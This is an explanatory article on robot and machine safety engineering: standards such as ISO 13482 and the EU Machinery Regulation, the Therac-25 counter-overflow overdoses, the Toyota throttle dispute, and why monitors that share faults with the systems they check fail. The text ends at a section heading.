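ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers three main types of robot: mobile servants, such as a robot that brings drinks; physical assistants, such as a powered exoskeleton; and person carriers. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards and reduce them, first through design, then protective functions, and finally instructions. When it came out, no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard an impact people can take without pain or injury.

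Jacobs's slides give the performance levels in a draft of that edition for person carriers. A small, slow machine with one standing passenger needed level c for its protective stop, and a large or fully autonomous one needed level e. Collision avoidance on the larger machines also needed level e, but the drafters acknowledged in a footnote that sensors might not reach it. If they didn't, the manufacturer had to reduce the sensors' limitations as far as reasonably practicable.

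The standard also allows safety measures other than stopping. ISO (2019), in a guide to applying it, explains that a robot working close to people can adjust its speed to their distance and movement, or limit its force when it hands something over. This flexibility matters most for walking robots, which still lack a certified stop that keeps them upright. However, it requires more of the safety layer to keep working while the robot moves. For example, a speed limit protects people only if the robot keeps measuring its speed correctly.

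### The revision of ISO 13482 and its critics

National standards bodies voted on ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the standard's second edition, between August and November 2024. The draft extends the standard to commercial service robots, drops person carriers and adds clauses on cyber security. It also leaves out lawn mowers and cleaning robots that have their own standards, so it would not have applied to the Miimo. The new edition became a final draft on 24 July 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it as awaiting approval. The 2014 edition remains current until the new one is published.

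Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision falls short. In a May 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, Lee argues that safety depends on people as well as the robot, because the robot changes what people do and their reactions change what it perceives and does next. For example, a robot may slow down correctly for an older woman, who takes this as a sign to walk in front of it just as it speeds up again. She could fall even if each of the robot's functions worked as designed.

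Lee says the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria or test methods for the hazards that arise from this interaction. Lee thinks restricting the robot to well-defined conditions won't solve the problem, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard should treat as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users, but the working groups do not systematically include them.

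The drafters do not appear to have answered Lee directly, but their documents explain some of their reasoning. The 2024 draft explains that hazards vary with the type of robot, its purpose and how people install and use it, so a risk assessment has to determine the protective measures where the listed ones do not fit. A separate ISO report gives test methods for personal care robots. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. Jacobs and Virk (2014) argued that even the first edition was an improvement, because manufacturers had previously carried a relatively high residual risk. Virk chaired the group that wrote that edition.

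The draft is also more demanding than a quick reading of Lee's criticism might suggest. It has subclauses on verification and validation for autonomous decisions, and a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. Its lack of an enforcement mechanism is unsurprising, since governments handle enforcement. Lee's point about tests is harder to answer, because a company whose risk assessment overlooks a toddler hanging on to the robot's arm will probably not choose a test for it.

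### What EU law will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes some of these ideas legal duties. It covers robot mowers and many service robots, but generally not robot vacuums and other ordinary household appliances, which come under the EU's rules for electrical and radio equipment. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly note written after an amendment in July 2026. Some provisions already apply, and Certifico, an Italian technical publisher, lists their dates. Machines that go on sale before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

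Under the regulation, faults in a control system's hardware or logic and foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation. The system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. The regulation does not prescribe a category or performance level. A manufacturer would normally use standards such as ISO 13849-1 to show that it has met the requirement.

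Stricter rules apply to safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the robot when it detects one. An independent body must assess these components before sale, while manufacturers can assess most lower-risk machines themselves. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and record data about its safety-related decisions. These records could help investigators learn why a robot failed to stop, but they can't include a person the camera never detected. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and never changes after sale.

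The July 2026 amendment made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Previously the EU's AI Act would have applied alongside it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that, under the AI Act, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience or automation doesn't count. If regulators treat machinery similarly, whether AI counts as having a safety function will depend largely on how a company describes its product. A company could describe a vision system that steers a robot round furniture and toddlers as navigation, and leave it out of the safety assessment. The company would then need some other function to protect toddlers.

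### Recalls after sale in the United States

The United States relies more on action after sale. Most consumer robots do not need government approval or an independent assessment before sale, although many manufacturers follow voluntary standards. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial hazard, generally within 24 hours of learning of it. The company and the commission then usually agree on a recall, as they did for the LawnBott after it had been on sale for two years.

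This arrangement works poorly for silent faults, which may cause no complaints until someone gets hurt. But the contrast with Europe is smaller than it looks. Many European manufacturers assess their own machines, and the British authorities recalled the Miimo under rules from the EU's older directive.

### Faults that the tests miss

A robot can pass every test in these standards and still hurt someone because its specification is wrong. Lee's question about whose body counts as normal has practical consequences here, because a designer might set a bumper to trigger at a force that a healthy adult barely notices but that knocks over a frail person. A category 4 bumper will trigger at that force very reliably. Neither a second channel nor a self-test will help, since neither checks whether that force is safe.

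The standards can also miss mechanical faults outside the circuit. The class B tests check the processor and its connections, which the Miimo's stuck shaft would not have affected. ISO 13849-1 covers the sensor and the parts that stop the motor, so a designer who follows it has to consider a jammed bumper. But the standard lets designers exclude a fault from the analysis if they can justify treating it as very unlikely. If the justification is wrong, the calculated performance level will still seem adequate because the calculation left out the fault.

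The test equipment in a category 2 system can also fail without affecting the robot's behaviour. If it breaks in March and the main channel fails in June, nothing will detect the second failure. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 limits this risk by requiring the test equipment to last, on average, at least half as long as the channel it tests. Self-tests can also check one another to some extent. For example, STMicroelectronics includes a watchdog test in its start-up routine. A designer can implement this test by letting the timer run out on purpose and checking that the processor resets. But a mower that stays switched on from April to October may run the start-up routine only once a season.

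## A safety check that the software sometimes skipped: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on lawsuits, letters, and US and Canadian government records. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven machines.

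Investigators traced the last of these accidents to a safety check that the software sometimes skipped. The self-tests that appliance standards require would have missed this mistake because it was in the program rather than the processor.

### The turntable and the six overdoses

The accelerator's beam is too concentrated for living tissue, so a turntable moves different equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam out. For X-rays, the beam strikes a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the resulting rays. The filter absorbs so much that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a 1995 book. In the turntable's third position, called field light, a mirror and an ordinary lamp show staff where the beam will land. The accelerator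 should never fire with the turntable in this position.

The main hazard was a strong beam firing while the turntable was in the wrong place. Three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer, which both moved the turntable and checked where it was.

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are estimates, because clinics that simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

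| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Unknown |
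| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Missed correction |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Missed correction |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose | Counter |

### How a counter switched off the check

On 17 January 1987, a patient in Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. The operator turned the turntable to field light to check the patient's position, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable into place for treatment. The console displayed "beam ready", and the operator started the beam. After five or six seconds the machine paused, showing no dose. The operator pressed the proceed key, and the machine fired again. The patient reported a burning feeling in the chest, but the console still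 showed only the 7 rads from two earlier test exposures.

The turntable had stayed at field light. The software had a check for this situation, which Leveson and Turner describe. While the machine waited for the set-up to finish, a routine called Set-Up Test ran repeatedly, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another part of the program then read Class3. If the value was not zero, the program checked the turntable equipment and, if it was out of position, recorded an error that blocked the beam. If the value was zero, the program skipped the check.

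Class3 occupied one byte, which is eight binary digits and can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 (11111111 in binary) would give 100000000, which has nine digits. The ninth digit doesn't fit, so the byte goes back to 00000000. If the count starts at zero, the values run like this:

| Pass through Set-Up Test | Value of Class3 | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 2 | 2 | Runs |
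| 255 | 255 | Runs |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

A single set-up could involve several hundred passes, so the counter might reach zero more than once with a patient on the table. The overdose happened because the operator gave the "set" command just as the counter reached zero. The software had recorded no error, so it allowed the beam to start at full energy with no target in place and nothing to spread it.

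The console showed no dose because the ion chambers that measure the beam also sit on the turntable, and the field-light position has none. With the turntable in the wrong place, the operator lost the reading that should have revealed the accident.

### Why ordinary testing missed it

The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the counter returned to zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. A tester who gave the "set" command at a random moment would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing so while the counter was at zero. The chance of missing the error in n independent attempts is (255/256)ⁿ. After 10 attempts, the tester would have a 96% chance of having seen nothing wrong, and after 100 attempts, a 68% chance. The tester would need nearly 1,200 attempts to have a 99% chance of finding the error.

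A tester could notice a skipped check only if the turntable was in the wrong position. Otherwise, skipping the check made no difference, and nothing on the console showed that the program had skipped it. Most hours of normal use therefore did not test the check. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

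After the Yakima accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine, and it worked perfectly. They spent a week on the hardware before they examined the software and found the error.

Frequent proof tests, which limit the harm from a stuck sensor, would have helped little here because the counter error was a systematic failure. It was present in every machine from the start, and the check still passed almost every test.

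AECL corrected the error by making Set-Up Test put a fixed nonzero number into Class3 on every pass instead of adding one, so the value could no longer roll over to zero.

### The same error in a machine with hardware interlocks

A skipped software check was so dangerous because little else protected the patient from the beam. Earlier machines had electrical and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from starting unless the equipment is in place. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, kept these interlocks and used its computer mainly for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on the computer for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all of it in hardware.

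In both Tyler accidents, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays by habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction completed in that time. One part of the program then moved the turntable to the electron position, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading that was far too low, because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers.

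The Therac-20 contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the machine's fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. Leveson and Turner recount that Borger found the students were triggering the error by editing the prescription in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits then kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt.

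The same error killed two people in Tyler but only blew fuses in Chicago, where the Therac-20 had hardware interlocks. This is unusually direct evidence for independent hardware, but only for the missed correction, because investigators did not report finding the Yakima counter in the Therac-20. The interlocks made the failure safe, but for a long time nobody asked why the fuses kept blowing. Meanwhile, AECL's engineers had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without the company's quality assurance manager knowing.

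AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 also missed the problem. It covered the hardware but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. Leveson argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software was reliable, in that it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, but it was not safe, because even a rare failure could kill a patient.

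The case for using software is that it can monitor more conditions than a set of switches, and that hardware fails too, as the Miimo's sensor did. Leveson and Turner argue that hardware failures are easier to guard against because hardware usually fails in fewer ways, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. They do not propose keeping software out of dangerous machines.

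### A microswitch and a 100,000-fold improvement

AECL had a chance to find the software problems in the summer of 1985. In Hamilton, the machine paused repeatedly and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the "proceed" key four times, and the patient was badly burned. AECL couldn't reproduce the failure, but it suspected that one of the three switches on the turntable had briefly failed.

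The suspicion was a reasonable starting point. When AECL's engineers simulated switch faults, they found that one wrong signal could make the turntable's position ambiguous. They improved the system by redesigning it to tolerate any single switch failure. AECL then told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet in its final incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could only suspect the cause of the accident.

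The figure was unsupported even if the work on the switches was excellent. Suppose switch failures had caused 90% of the danger and software errors the other 10%. Making the switches 100,000 times more reliable would remove almost all of the 90% but none of the 10%, so the machine would be only about ten times safer. A 100,000-fold improvement is possible only if practically all the danger comes from the switches, and AECL had not shown that. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose, because it resembled the 1987 accident in Yakima, but nobody has been able to confirm this.

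The claim also made later accidents harder to recognise. In December 1985, three months after AECL modified the machine at Yakima, a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered many explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to check whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault, and quoted AECL's figure as a reason. AECL replied to the hospital that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the burn.

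Others had meanwhile asked for protection that did not depend on finding the right cause. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended measuring the turntable's position separately from the computer, using a potentiometer, a component whose electrical resistance changes as the turntable rotates. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986, but AECL did not install one at that time. The bureau also wanted dose-rate faults to stop treatment completely, so that nobody could restart the beam by pressing one key, but AECL only reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three.

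After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers again couldn't reproduce the failure and suggested an electrical problem. The clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April 1986, and the second patient received a fatal dose four days later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They had to edit the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer could reproduce it only after Hager explained how fast to type.

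AECL first sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with tape. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or the danger. In September, AECL told the FDA that its planned corrections improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The Yakima machine did not yet have these corrections when the counter error caused an accident there in January 1987. AECL's quality assurance manager said that they would have prevented the accident, but by then the FDA had little reason to believe this. FDA staff warned in an internal memo that even if AECL fixed the turntable error, the software could still contain other dangerous errors.

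### The final corrections

In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. The FDA said that correcting the known software errors would not be enough, and required an interlock on the turntable. It later classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, counted only 48 Class I recalls among the 1,635 medical device recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1988.

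AECL issued its fifth and final correction plan on 21 July 1987. These were the main changes:

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Independent hardware shutdown | Stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation |
| Potentiometer on the turntable | Gives operators a separate reading of its exact position |
| Turntable interlock | Keeps the beam off at field light or between positions |
| Interlock with the bending magnet | Makes sure the target and filter are in place for X-rays |
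| Foot switch | Certain parts move only while the operator holds it down |
| Software shutdown | Adds a second way to stop after one excessive pulse |
| Full stop after any dose-related fault | Makes the operator re-enter the whole prescription |
| Clear error messages and fewer editing keys | Reduces confusion at the console |
| Corrections to the known errors | Removes the causes of the Tyler and 1987 Yakima accidents |

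The manufacturer also made 23 other software changes and issued new manuals. The hardware shutdown is valuable because it doesn't require anyone to predict which error will cause the next overdose. Before the changes, the machine cut the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. But the original design for the new circuit relied on the ion chambers, and no ion chamber is in the beam when the turntable is in the field-light position, so the circuit might not have reacted properly in Yakima. The turntable interlock covers that case.

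A further safety analysis recommended ten hardware changes. An outside consultant had inspected the code that controlled electron scanning and energy selection and found no path that would make it malfunction. But the code was too complex for the inspection to justify much confidence, and AECL added computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

The refitted machines stayed in service, and Huff (2003) writes that no more accidents were reported. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were only eleven machines and they had run for about two years before the first known overdose.

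### What applies to a home robot

The Therac-25 could deliver a fatal dose in less than a second, and each patient was in the path of the beam by design. A robot mower usually runs with nobody near the blade, and a robot vacuum can't do comparable harm. A home robot therefore doesn't need every protection a radiation machine needs, although the hazards are more similar if the robot is strong enough to crush a hand.

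Software practice has also changed. One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software in assembly language, which gives the processor its instructions almost one by one, and AECL produced very little documentation. The computer had too little memory to keep a proper record of events. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, considers these methods obsolete but thinks much of the overconfidence behind them remains. Engineers still replace hardware protection with software and assume that code that was safe in one product will be safe in the next.

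Reusing software in a home robot could go wrong as it did between the Therac-20 and Therac-25. Suppose a company's first mower has a lift switch wired directly into the blade motor's power supply. An error in the software that reads the switch would do no harm, because lifting the mower cuts the power anyway. If the next model keeps the software but leaves out the direct wiring to save money, the old error becomes dangerous.

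Counters still overflow, and rare errors matter more when there are more machines. If 10,000 mowers each start once a day and one start in 256 skips a safety check, about 39 mowers a day will run without it. Somebody would get hurt only if the check was needed during one of those runs. With eleven machines, the same error could stay hidden for years.

Lecture notes from NYU list three alternatives to the Therac-25's way of checking its set-up: asking the operator to confirm it, having the software check the whole set-up just before the beam starts, and using hardware interlocks. The notes suggest a machine should probably have all three. A mower could use the last two, by reading its lift and tilt sensors just before the blades start each time and by wiring a lift switch into the motor's power supply. Asking for confirmation makes less sense for a machine that starts by itself while the family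 is indoors.

Training the Therac-25's operators didn't protect the patients. Some clinics had as many as 40 dose-rate faults in a day, nearly all harmless, and operators got used to pressing "proceed". Instructors had told one operator that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A mower's owner who sees the same false alarm every week will probably learn to dismiss it just as quickly.

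Trained staff made a bigger difference after the accidents. Hager could recreate the failure and measure the dose, and physicists at different clinics compared notes and pressed AECL for changes. A household has no comparable expert, and an owner whose mower once failed to stop can seldom show why. The evidence has to come from the robot's records and from a manufacturer willing to investigate a single odd report.

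A manufacturer's claim that a software update has fixed a safety fault is unconvincing if its engineers never made the robot fail. Good evidence would include a way to trigger the failure, an explanation of how it happens, and a repeat of the same trial after the update. If the engineers can't reproduce the failure, it is better to add a protection that works whatever the cause than to quote a figure for how much safer the robot has become.

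## A fault that may also disable its own monitor: the Toyota throttle dispute

Engineers still disagree about whether the software in Toyota's electronic throttle ever made a car speed up by itself. A physicist settled the argument about the cause of the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler by learning to make the machine fail at will, but nobody has done this with Toyota's throttle.

The best-known case began in September 2007, when Jean Bookout could not stop her 2005 Toyota Camry as she left an Oklahoma highway. She pulled the parking brake, and the rear tires left skid marks 100 and 50 feet long, according to *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*, by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies. The car still crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and ended up in an embankment. The crash seriously injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in 2013, the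 software expert Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs that a single fault could take the throttle out of the driver's control and also disable most of the protections against that loss of control.

### How an electronic throttle works

The throttle is a valve that limits how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power the engine produces. In older cars, a cable connects it to the accelerator pedal. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable with sensors, a computer and a motor. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes several layers of protection for this system.

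Two sensors measure the pedal's position. Both voltages rise as the driver presses the pedal, but the second starts 0.8 volts higher than the first. If the two signal wires touch, the voltage difference disappears and the computer can recognise the fault, which it could not do if the two signals were normally identical.

The main processor reads the pedal and drives the throttle motor. A separate monitoring chip checks that the main processor is working. The monitoring chip can cut the motor's power, but it doesn't repeat the main processor's calculations. A watchdog resets the main processor if its software hangs. If either chip resets, the motor loses power and springs return the throttle valve to just above idle.

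The system also has five fail-safe modes. The throttle's full range is 84 degrees.

| Fail-safe mode | Typical trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limp home | One pedal sensor fails | The other sensor controls the throttle, which opens by about 15 degrees at most |
| Idle only | Both pedal sensors fail | The engine idles |
| Throttle motor off | A throttle sensor or the motor fails | Springs hold the valve at 6.5 degrees |
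| Fuel cut | The pedal is up but the engine exceeds 2,500 rpm | Fuel stops until the engine slows to 1,100 rpm |
| Engine off | A processor fails, or the valve sticks open | The engine stops |

Most of these modes keep the car moving slowly, because a car that stops suddenly in traffic is also dangerous. Like a walking robot, a car has no single state that is safe in every situation.

The driver can still brake, and NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes. But an open throttle can weaken them indirectly. Engine vacuum multiplies the force of the driver's foot about five times, and an engine with a wide-open throttle produces little vacuum. Pumping the pedal two or three times can use up the vacuum held in reserve. In a government test, a Camry without this assistance could still slow down reasonably well with the throttle open to 35 degrees, but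 the driver had to press the pedal with 112 pounds of force.

### What investigators found in 2011

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, had asked NASA for the study after thousands of complaints. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of software, tested six cars whose owners had complained, and exposed the cars to strong electromagnetic interference. The interference sometimes slowed or stalled an engine but never made one speed up.

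The US Department of Transportation announced that the two agencies had found no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration. The only mechanical causes they knew of were sticking and trapped pedals, and Toyota had already recalled cars to fix both. In many low-speed crashes, NHTSA thought the driver had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and data recorders in cars it inspected supported this.

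In a statement printed by WardsAuto, Toyota said its design ensured that a "real world, un-commanded acceleration" could not occur. NASA had not concluded this. It wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", and that no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex electronics were free of errors.

According to NASA's figures, owners reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles of driving, while Toyota reported 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010. At the reported rate, those tests would produce an average of 0.025 incidents. Even if a software fault had caused every reported incident, there was about a 97.5% chance that Toyota's test drivers would not have encountered it. Real incidents may be more common than reports, but they would have to be far more common for the tests to be much evidence against such a fault.

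The study found one hidden fault in a real car. A tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly connected the two signals in a pedal sensor. At first the computer detected the fault, lit the warning lamp and entered limp-home mode. But after a restart, a driver who pressed the pedal slowly could open the throttle fully, and pressing the brake no longer closed it. If a mechanic cleared the fault code, the lamp stayed off although the whisker was still there. The throttle still closed when the driver released the accelerator, so the car did not accelerate on its own. However, it had lost a layer of protection, and a second, very specific fault could in theory have opened the throttle. Warranty records showed no sign that the fault was widespread.

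NASA also described a hypothetical software fault that would escape every safety layer. The main processor would have to open the throttle by itself while it continued to run the engine properly, restart the watchdog and exchange normal signals with the monitoring chip. NASA could not devise a test for this fault and found no path in the software that led to it, though Barr later argued that he had found one.

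### The alleged failure, step by step

Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, reports that he and three other engineers studied Toyota's software over about 18 months. The main processor ran 24 separate programs, called tasks. An operating system shared out the processor's time among them and kept a table with one bit for each task. Barr's theory centres on a task that he calls Task X:

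1. A software error or a random electrical fault corrupts the processor's memory and changes Task X's bit in the table.
2. The operating system stops running Task X. The other 23 tasks carry on, so the engine still runs normally.
3. Task X used to read the accelerator pedal and calculate how far to open the throttle. That command now stays at its last value, and neither the pedal nor the cruise control has any effect.
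4. Another task, which drives the throttle motor, keeps reading the old command and holds the valve open.
5. None of the five fail-safe modes responds, because Task X ran all of them. Most fault codes also depended on Task X, so the computer may record nothing.
6. The watchdog doesn't reset the processor. A timer interrupt restarts its countdown whether or not Task X is running.
7. The monitoring chip notices nothing until the driver presses or releases the brake.

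The fifth step matters most to anyone designing a safety layer. If Barr is right, an error in a single bit could disable all five fail-safe modes along with the function they were guarding, so they would not be five independent protections.

Experts for the plaintiffs tested parts of this theory in real cars by stopping tasks on purpose. Barr's slides give the result for each of the 24 tasks when it alone stopped:

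| What happened | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog reset the computer | 1 |
| The engine stalled | 4 |
| A check responded, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |
| Nothing detected the failure in at least one test | 15 |

Eight of the 15 undetected tasks controlled the ignition sparks, and losing one would probably make the engine run badly rather than faster. Task X was among the four that needed a pedal movement. In one test of Task X, a car with cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

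Barr also disputed some of the information behind NASA's study. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but Barr said it lacked the hardware to do so. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Barr calculated 94%, before counting functions that call themselves. A stack that overflows can overwrite adjacent memory. NASA never received the monitoring chip's software, and Toyota had no copy because a supplier had written it.

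### The brake pedal and the missing evidence

NHTSA responded to Barr's theory in May 2015, when it rejected a request to investigate Toyota Corollas. The agency assessed the theory even though those cars had a control unit from a different supplier, with different software.

Much of the disagreement concerns what happens when the driver brakes. The monitoring chip receives the brake signal directly and a copy of it from the main processor. If Task X stops running, the copy stops updating. When the driver then presses the brake, the two signals differ, and the chip limits the throttle to less than 10 degrees. A driver whose accelerator stopped responding would therefore regain control by braking, which is the obvious response.

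The check doesn't work this way if the driver's foot is already on the brake when the task stops. The signals then agree until the driver lifts the foot completely, which few people would think to do in a runaway car. NHTSA replied that a braking driver has released the accelerator, so the throttle would freeze at idle. That is usually true, but not if the driver has a foot on each pedal. Barr argued that the same memory corruption might also change the throttle command. NHTSA pointed out that nobody had demonstrated this, and that stopping Task X in tests had never made the throttle open further. The test car that passed 90 mph doesn't contradict this, because a throttle stuck open can keep a car accelerating without opening further.

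Barr's theory therefore explains Bookout's crash only if the throttle was open and the driver's foot was on the brake when Task X died, and the driver never fully released the brake pedal afterwards. Barr considered this plausible because many people who pump the brakes don't lift their foot all the way.

NHTSA also looked for evidence in other cars. If Task X were stopping while people drove, some owners should have complained that the accelerator did nothing or that the engine lost power when they braked, and some cars should have stored the matching fault code. The agency found no sign of these in complaints or warranty data. Barr answered that restarting the car erases the evidence. He acknowledged that he could not identify with certainty which software defect had caused the crash, but he thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped.

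Barr's tests are good evidence that the design was weak, because they show that the loss of one task could disable both the throttle control and its fail-safes. They are much weaker evidence that this happened to Bookout, since the testers had to stop the task themselves. NHTSA's objections mostly concern whether the failure happened, which a safety engineer wouldn't need to settle before moving the fail-safes out of Task X.

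### What the verdict established

On 24 October 2013, the jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million to Bookout and Schwarz's family, as Dye (2013) reported for Reuters. The two sides settled confidentially the next day, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict. It had long argued that drivers caused many such crashes by stepping on the wrong pedal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

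The jury was split, and at least nine jurors, the minimum required, sided with the plaintiffs. They found against Toyota on product liability and in its favour on deceit, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims. They also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" of her rights. They did not have to state on the form which part of the car had failed.

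The jurors may not all have relied on the software evidence. Graham Esdale, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which showed that Bookout was braking. The marks are strong evidence that she tried to stop, but they can't show what was holding the throttle open or whether she was also pressing the accelerator.

The verdict established Toyota's liability to these plaintiffs, but not that a bit flipped in the Camry's memory, and the civil standard of proof requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Toyota's three earlier wins in acceleration trials are equally weak evidence about the software, because none of those cases involved the defect that Barr described.

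In April 2013, the plaintiffs' lawyers in a separate federal case against Toyota told the court that their software experts had been unable to reproduce unintended acceleration under driving conditions. NHTSA noted this in the Federal Register (2016) when it turned down another request for an investigation, but added that its refusal was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

### What a monitor can share with the system it checks

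Whatever happened in Oklahoma, the design illustrates a general problem. A monitor protects against a fault only if the fault leaves the monitor working, and a monitor may share more with the system it checks than a block diagram shows.

In the Camry, the throttle control and the checks on it allegedly ran in the same software task. Checks that run on the same processor as the function they monitor can also share its memory, so one runaway program in a home robot can overwrite both the speed command and the limit that should cap it. Even two separate chips may draw on one power supply. If a weak battery lets the voltage sag when the robot's arm lifts something heavy, both chips can misbehave at the same time.

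A shared input is easier to overlook. In the Camry, the pedal signal reached the main processor through a converter in the monitoring chip. A fault in that converter could give the main processor a false reading, and a monitor that relied on the same reading would not detect the error.

The monitor and the system it checks can also depend on the same assumption. The Camry's brake check relied on the driver pressing or releasing the brake after the fault. A robot's designer might similarly assume that a person being squeezed will push back, and build a monitor that triggers only when the force rises. If the person has fainted, the monitor won't trigger. Separate processors and power supplies wouldn't help, because the hardware would be working as the designer intended.

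### Why more checkers do not solve the problem

A second monitor could check the first, but the second can also fail silently, so it would need its own monitor, and so on indefinitely.

Extra checkers also help less and less if one cause can disable them all. Suppose each checker catches 90% of the dangerous faults that get past the others, but 1% of faults, perhaps in a common power supply, disable every checker at once. With n checkers, the share of faults that nothing catches is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

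| Number of checkers | Missed faults if the checkers are independent | Missed faults with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The second checker is worth having. The fourth removes less than a tenth of a percentage point, but adds parts that can fail and false alarms that annoy the owner. Giving one checker its own power supply would help much more.

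In practice, designers end the chain of checkers with a part that reaches the safe state without one. The Camry's throttle springs, for example, close the valve whenever the motor loses power. A robot vacuum could have a relay that connects the wheel motors only while it receives a steady current, so that a dead monitor, a broken wire or an empty battery would each stop the wheels. But a relay's contacts can weld together, so a person or an automatic test has to open the relay now and then to check for this.

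### Monitoring by question and answer

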